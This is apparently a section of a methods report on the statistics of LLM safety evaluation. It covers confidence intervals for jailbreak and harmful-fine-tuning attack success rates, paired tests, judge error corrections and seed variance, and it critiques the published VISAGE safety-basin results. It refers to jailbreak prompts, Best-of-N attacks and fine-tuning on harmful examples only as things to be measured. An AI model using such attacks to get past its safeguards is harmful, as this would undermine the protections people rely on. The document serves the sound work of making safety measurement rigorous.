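A second team that measured the same model would get a slightly different curve. How different depends on which parts of the experiment the team repeats exactly and which it draws afresh. Six parts can change:

| Source of error | What a second measurement might change | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| prompts | which harmful requests are on the list | more prompts |
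| decoding | the wording of an answer, and sometimes the decision to refuse | several answers per prompt |
| judge | the labels on borderline or broken text | human labels for a sample of answers |
| direction | the random numbers that define the line | more directions |
| fine-tuning run | the order of the training data and other random choices | more runs |
| grid spacing | the step sizes at which the team tests the model | more points near the edge |

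Adding prompts does not reduce error from other sources, such as the choice of prompt wording, judge and temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that error bars computed from the number of test items alone become less likely to contain the true value as items are added, because the bars shrink while the error from these other sources stays the same.

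### Error bars for a refusal count

With 80 prompts, one changed answer moves the attack success rate (ASR) by 1.25 points. This is a counting step and not a margin of error, a distinction that *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) draws for software that detects network intrusions. The margin comes from the binomial distribution. If k of n attacks succeed, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from the true rate at which k or more successes would have a chance of 2.5% to the rate at which k or fewer would. For k = 0 the upper end has a simple formula:

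1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 80 prompts this gives 4.5%. A floor of 0% is therefore compatible with a model that complies with one harmful request in 22.

| Measured ASR | Interval, 80 prompts | Interval, 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 4.5% | 0 to 0.7% |
| 5% | 1.4 to 12.3% | 3.3 to 7.2% |
| 10% | 4.4 to 18.8% | 7.6 to 12.9% |
| 50% | 39 to 61% | 46 to 54% |

The intervals treat the prompts as random draws from a larger population of harmful requests. Peng and colleagues instead used the first 80 prompts in AdvBench, which seem to succeed more often than the rest. They fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, and in all six cases the attack success rate was higher on the 80 prompts than on all 520, by 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points. After 100 examples, LLaMA2-7B-chat complied with all of the first 80 prompts and refused 24 of the other 440. Fewer than 2% of random samples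 of 80 prompts would include none of those 24.

AdvBench also contains near-duplicate prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) pooled it with HarmBench and removed near-identical requests, which left 491 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. Two versions of one request carry less information than two different requests, so the binomial interval is somewhat too narrow. The standard remedy for questions with several paraphrases is to resample whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when computing the error bars, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

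### Comparing two points on a curve

All the altered models along a line answer the same prompts, so their sampling errors are correlated. An unusually easy set of prompts raises the whole curve, so the differences between points are more reliable than the error bars on each point suggest. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends testing the question-by-question differences between two models instead of comparing their averages. According to the literature summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, this paired test can be several times more powerful.

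For refusals the paired test is easy to do by hand. One counts the prompts whose label changed between the two models and asks how often a fair coin would split them so unevenly. Suppose the ASR is 10% at α = 0.25 and 20% at α = 0.30, or 8 and 16 prompts out of 80. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value (the chance of so large a difference if there were none) of 7%. The paired result depends on how the eight extra successes came about:

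| Refusal to compliance | Compliance to refusal | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 prompts | 0 prompts | 0.8% |
| 14 prompts | 6 prompts | 11.5% |

The two rows have the same ASR values, so they look identical on a plot. The labels for each prompt would distinguish them.

At least six prompts must change, all in the same direction, to get a p-value below 5%. Starting from a floor of 0%, the ASR must therefore reach 7.5% before an 80-prompt test can show that the altered model is less safe than the original on harmful requests in general. Comparing 20 points on a plot with the centre also gives 20 chances of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, which raises the minimum change to ten prompts, or 12.5%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, reanalysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between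 adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction.

### Asking the same question again

Peng and colleagues used greedy decoding so that a repeat run would give the same answers. Larsen tested how far this holds by running four models of 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful prompts, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words). A language model then labelled the 70,080 answers as refusing, partly complying or complying.

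At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The likely cause is that rounding on graphics processors can vary between runs when they process prompts in batches. Most of the differences were only in wording, but the label changed for 5.1% of prompts with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen. Some of these label changes came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to identical answers for 9 of 154 Qwen prompts.

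Sampling noise is small for a safety plot at the original weights. One greedy answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five answers in 98.7% of cases, so about one prompt in 80 would get the wrong label. At temperature 1, agreement fell to 90.3%, or about eight wrong labels in 80 prompts. Across all temperatures and seeds, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model.

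The noise probably grows towards the edge of a basin. In each model Larsen tested, the prompts it complied with more often also had less stable labels, and an altered model near the edge complies with many prompts some of the time. He tested only unaltered models, so the size of the increase is unknown. Repeating the greedy run at two or three points near the edge would measure it.

Extra answers per prompt can't replace extra prompts. Suppose that at the edge half of the prompts succeed 20% of the time and the other half 80%. With one answer to each of 80 prompts, the standard error of the ASR (the typical size of its error) is 5.6 points. With a thousand answers to each, it is still 3.4 points, because the list might have contained more of the prompts that succeed 80% of the time. Doubling the list to 160 prompts with one answer each lowers the standard error to 4.0 points and takes only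 twice as many answers as the original 80.

### What a judge's mistakes do to the height

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate that an imperfect judge reports. For the ASR, let the judge's sensitivity be the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate the share of harmless answers that it flags. Then

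observed ASR = true ASR × sensitivity + (1 − true ASR) × false-positive rate

With a true ASR of 2%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the observed ASR is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%. Nearly three quarters of the reported successes are mistakes. Solving the equation for the true ASR gives the usual correction:

true ASR = (observed ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

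Here the corrected ASR is 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. Estimating the two error rates from human labels adds uncertainty. With 80 prompts and 100 hand-labelled answers of each kind, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval for the corrected ASR of roughly 0 to 10%.

Judge error is harder to correct when the measured floor is exactly 0%. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of agents that handle customer transactions, examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults. When a judge flags nothing, no reweighting of its output can recover the true rate (*Catching One in Five*, 2026). Only independent human labels can then set an upper limit on that rate. If those labels showed that the judge caught 20% of successful attacks, zero flags in 80 answers would be compatible with a true ASR of up to about 23%.

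A constant error rate shifts and compresses a curve but keeps its shape. Error rates that change along the horizontal axis bend it. In this invented example the true ASR is 2% everywhere and the sensitivity is 90%, but the judge mistakes more and more harmless text for compliance as the model breaks down, as a list of refusal phrases does with gibberish:

| α | True ASR | False-positive rate | Observed ASR |
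|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 30% | 31.2% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 60% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 95% | 94.9% |

The plot shows a basin with a steep wall, even though the share of harmful answers never changes. Correcting every point with the error rates measured at the original weights hardly helps, since it only lowers the value at α = 0.3 from 31.2% to 30.8%.

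Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models with one shared set of error rates. Fiedler scored a judge by adding its sensitivity to its specificity (the share of negatives it labels correctly) and subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction magnifies errors in the shared rates in proportion to 1 divided by this score. In the worst case, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the less accurate model. A safety plot therefore needs human labels from several points along the line.

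### How good the judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most detailed recent evidence on judges of harmful answers. The study compared the labels of four widely used judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers. The answers came from four open-weight models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, attacked with 100 HarmBench requests and five methods, ranging from plain requests to automated jailbreak searches. People rated the answers from 1 (refuses outright) to 5 (complies fully), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

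On a subset of 2,746 answers, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, the judges did little better than guessing. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-weight Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful did not help. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge had a ranking score (AUROC) between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

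These figures overstate how often judges err at the centre of a basin. The human raters saw only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge recognizes. They rated 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) harmful. (The paper evidently swaps the percentages, printing 78% next to this number and 22% next to the 5,205 harmless answers.) The results matter more near the edge, where answers are half-hearted, off the subject or badly written. The team expects distorted text to confuse judges, but it did not test models with altered weights.

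The choice of judge and prompts can also change a paper's conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that findings about the effects of fine-tuning changed with the safety benchmark and the evaluator.

### Directions and fine-tuning runs

Chen et al. draw each random landscape along a single direction and separately use Clopper-Pearson bounds to check how many directions keep the basin. Peng and colleagues average over three directions because the result was close to the average over eight. This comparison understates the error from using only three, because the eight include the same three. If results for single directions have standard deviation s, the two averages typically differ by 0.46s, but an average of three typically differs from the true mean by 0.58s.

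A related experiment shows how much results can vary between random draws of the noise. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds noise to a model's activations instead of its weights. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three random seeds gave 42%, 56% and 65% on one measure of attack success, and between 92% and 98% on another. The mean on the first measure is 54%, but with only three draws its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 83%.

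Fine-tuning adds another source of randomness. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on either Dolly or Alpaca for five rounds. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed raised the share of requests that the Llama model fulfilled after four rounds on Dolly from 73% to 82%. Repeated tests of a single model at temperature 0.7 also gave different scores, and the spread was generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

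Other experiments found less variation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row. Across three seeds, the final ASR on 240 HarmBench prompts had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points, depending on the method. Task order had a much larger effect, with Llama's final ASR ranging from 19.6% to 52.1%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance in accuracy between training seeds was about twice the sampling variance, even with greedy decoding and a fixed benchmark.

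### What the 2024 numbers support

Peng and colleagues give two VISAGE scores for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, 73.26 in the table on fine-tuning and 77.37 in the table on system prompts. If the scores differ because each used a fresh draw of three directions, the 4.1-point gap is a rough estimate of how much two such averages differ by chance, and two models would need scores about 8 points apart to be distinguished. One pair of numbers is a poor basis for this estimate, but the paper has no other repeat measurement. In the default ranking of LLaMA3, LLaMA2, Mistral and Vicuna, the gaps between neighbours are 5.1, 3.3 and 4.7 points, and only the last would reach 8 points if the lower Vicuna score were used.

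The table on system prompts also contradicts the text's claim that LLaMA2's system prompt "universally enhances safety across models". Among the four models with a different default prompt, switching to LLaMA2's prompt raised the score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 from 74.1 to 85.7 and that of Vicuna-7B-v1.5 from 77.4 to 81.6. It lowered the score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 from 82.0 to 73.7 and that of Vicuna-7B-v1.3 from 82.0 to 80.2. The two Vicuna changes are small enough to be noise, but the two Mistral changes are large and in opposite directions.

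The main evidence that VISAGE predicts the effect of fine-tuning is a comparison between LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. After training on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2 had an ASR of 85.2% and Vicuna 89.2% (443 and 464 successes on 520 prompts). Treating the two as separate samples gives a difference of 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to 8.1. Comparing the models prompt by prompt could give much stronger evidence of a difference. If Vicuna refused only prompts that LLaMA2 also refused, the models would differ on 21 prompts, all in the same direction, and the p-value would be about one in a million. If they refused entirely different prompts, it would be about 8%. The published table doesn't show how much the refusals overlap.

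Even a decisive paired test would show only that these two fine-tuned models differ, since each comes from one run. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the top of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's range, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so a gap of 4.0 would not be unusual. LLaMA2 was also safer after 50 and 100 examples, by 3.8 and 1.3 points, which is slight evidence that the difference is real. But a score unrelated to fine-tuning would still rank two models correctly half the time. Huang and colleagues tested their safety score on six models in each of three families, and for one family the 95% interval of the rank correlation ran from 0.00 to 1.00.

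### Picking the best point on a grid

On a plane of 20 × 20 points, some of the 400 measurements are likely to be far from the true value by chance. Suppose every altered model on the plane has a true ASR of 10%, and each is tested on 80 prompts with independent errors. The lowest point will typically have 1 successful attack in 80 and the highest 17, so a flat surface would appear to contain some models with an ASR of 1% and others with 21%. The safest and least safe points measured on such a plane therefore mostly reflect sampling noise.

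Sampling noise is severe in the jailbreak curve for LLaMA2-7B-chat, where each point is measured on 6 prompts and one prompt moves the curve by 16.7 percentage points. The original model's 4 successes in 6 prompts have an exact 95% interval from 22% to 96%. Some altered copies had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the original, but this could be chance: if every altered copy had a true ASR of 67% and the errors were independent, at least one of 20 copies would have two successes or fewer 88% of the time. Neighbouring points are not independent, which lowers this figure, but not by enough to make the finding secure.

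The choice of prompts biases the curve in the same direction. The six prompts were included because they had worked against LLaMA2's exact weights. Almost any change to the weights can break an attack tuned to them, so the curve would tend to fall on both sides of the centre even if the altered models were no safer against new attacks. A fair test would search for new jailbreaks against the altered models with the same effort as for the original.

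Choosing the most extreme of many results also magnifies judge errors. A judge with a 5% false-positive rate flags at least one of 20 harmless answers 64% of the time, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) but the lowest after correction for false positives.

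Choosing points on one set of prompts and measuring them on another avoids selection bias. If a point looks unusually safe on 80 prompts, its attack success rate on 80 fresh prompts doesn't have that bias. When a follow-up to *Neural Thickets* did this for mathematics, only about a fifth of the selected alterations held up on the second set.

### Where the edge lies

On a grid with steps of 0.05, a plot can show only that safety failed somewhere between two neighbouring points. Two models whose curves first rise at the same grid point may lose safety at points up to 0.05 apart. If one curve rises a step later than the other, the true gap could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.1.

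This spacing is coarse compared with the differences in VISAGE. Three lines of 21 grid points make 63 in total. If the score averages over the whole line and the walls are vertical, moving one wall by one grid step changes the score by 1.6 points. The 3.3-point gap between LLaMA2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 would then amount to two grid points, spread over six walls. Vicuna's two scores would differ by between two and three grid points.

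Locating an edge more precisely takes only a few extra models. Once a coarse scan has found the interval in which the ASR crosses 50%, testing the midpoint halves that interval. Three successive tests narrow an interval of 0.05 to about 0.006, whereas refining the whole line to that spacing would take 140 extra models.

Noise in the ASR also limits how precisely the crossing can be located, by an amount that depends on the slope of the wall. With 80 prompts, the standard error at an ASR of 50% is 5.6 points. An error of that size shifts the crossing by 0.006 if the wall climbs from 0 to 100% over a distance of 0.1, and by 0.022 if it climbs over 0.4.

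### A budget for telling two edges apart

Suppose model A's edge seems to be at α = 0.30 and model B's at 0.35, where a model's edge means the step at which its ASR crosses 50%, averaged over both sides of the line. To detect a gap Δ in 80% of attempts, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the standard error of the difference has to be no more than Δ/2.8, or 0.018 here. Let s be the standard deviation of the edge between directions, D the number of directions per model, n the number of prompts and w the distance over which the wall climbs. The condition is

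2s²/D + w²/(2n) ≤ (Δ/2.8)²

The second term assumes that an unlucky list of prompts shifts the edge equally in every direction. It also ignores that giving both models the same prompts reduces the noise in their comparison, so it tends to overestimate that noise.

With s = 0.05 and w = 0.2, using about 32 directions and 125 prompts takes the least compute. Each direction needs 11 points spaced 0.1 apart to locate both walls roughly, and four more to halve the interval around each wall twice. At 15 altered models per direction, each original model requires 480 altered models and 60,000 answers, about 12 times as many answers as three lines with 80 prompts need.

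Under the same assumptions, an experiment with three directions and 80 prompts can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.12 or more. If the edge varies half as much between directions, which is roughly what Vicuna's two scores suggest, the limit is about 0.07. A pilot with eight directions would give a better estimate of s, though it could still be off by up to a factor of two.

Small gaps quickly become impractical to confirm because the required numbers of directions (D) and prompts (n) both grow with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap. If the VISAGE scores of LLaMA2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 reflect edges 0.016 apart, confirming the gap would take about 300 directions, 1,160 prompts and 5.2 million answers for each model, but AdvBench has only 520 prompts.

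Comparing two released models requires no extra training runs, because each model exists in only one version. Showing that one fine-tuning method leaves a wider basin than another requires multiple runs of each method, because each could have produced many different models. If the basin's edge varies by 0.02 between runs, ten runs per method with four directions each and 180 prompts would be enough to detect a gap of 0.05. This takes 108,000 answers per method. When all the runs start from the same model, using the same directions for both methods makes the comparison paired, so fewer directions may be enough.
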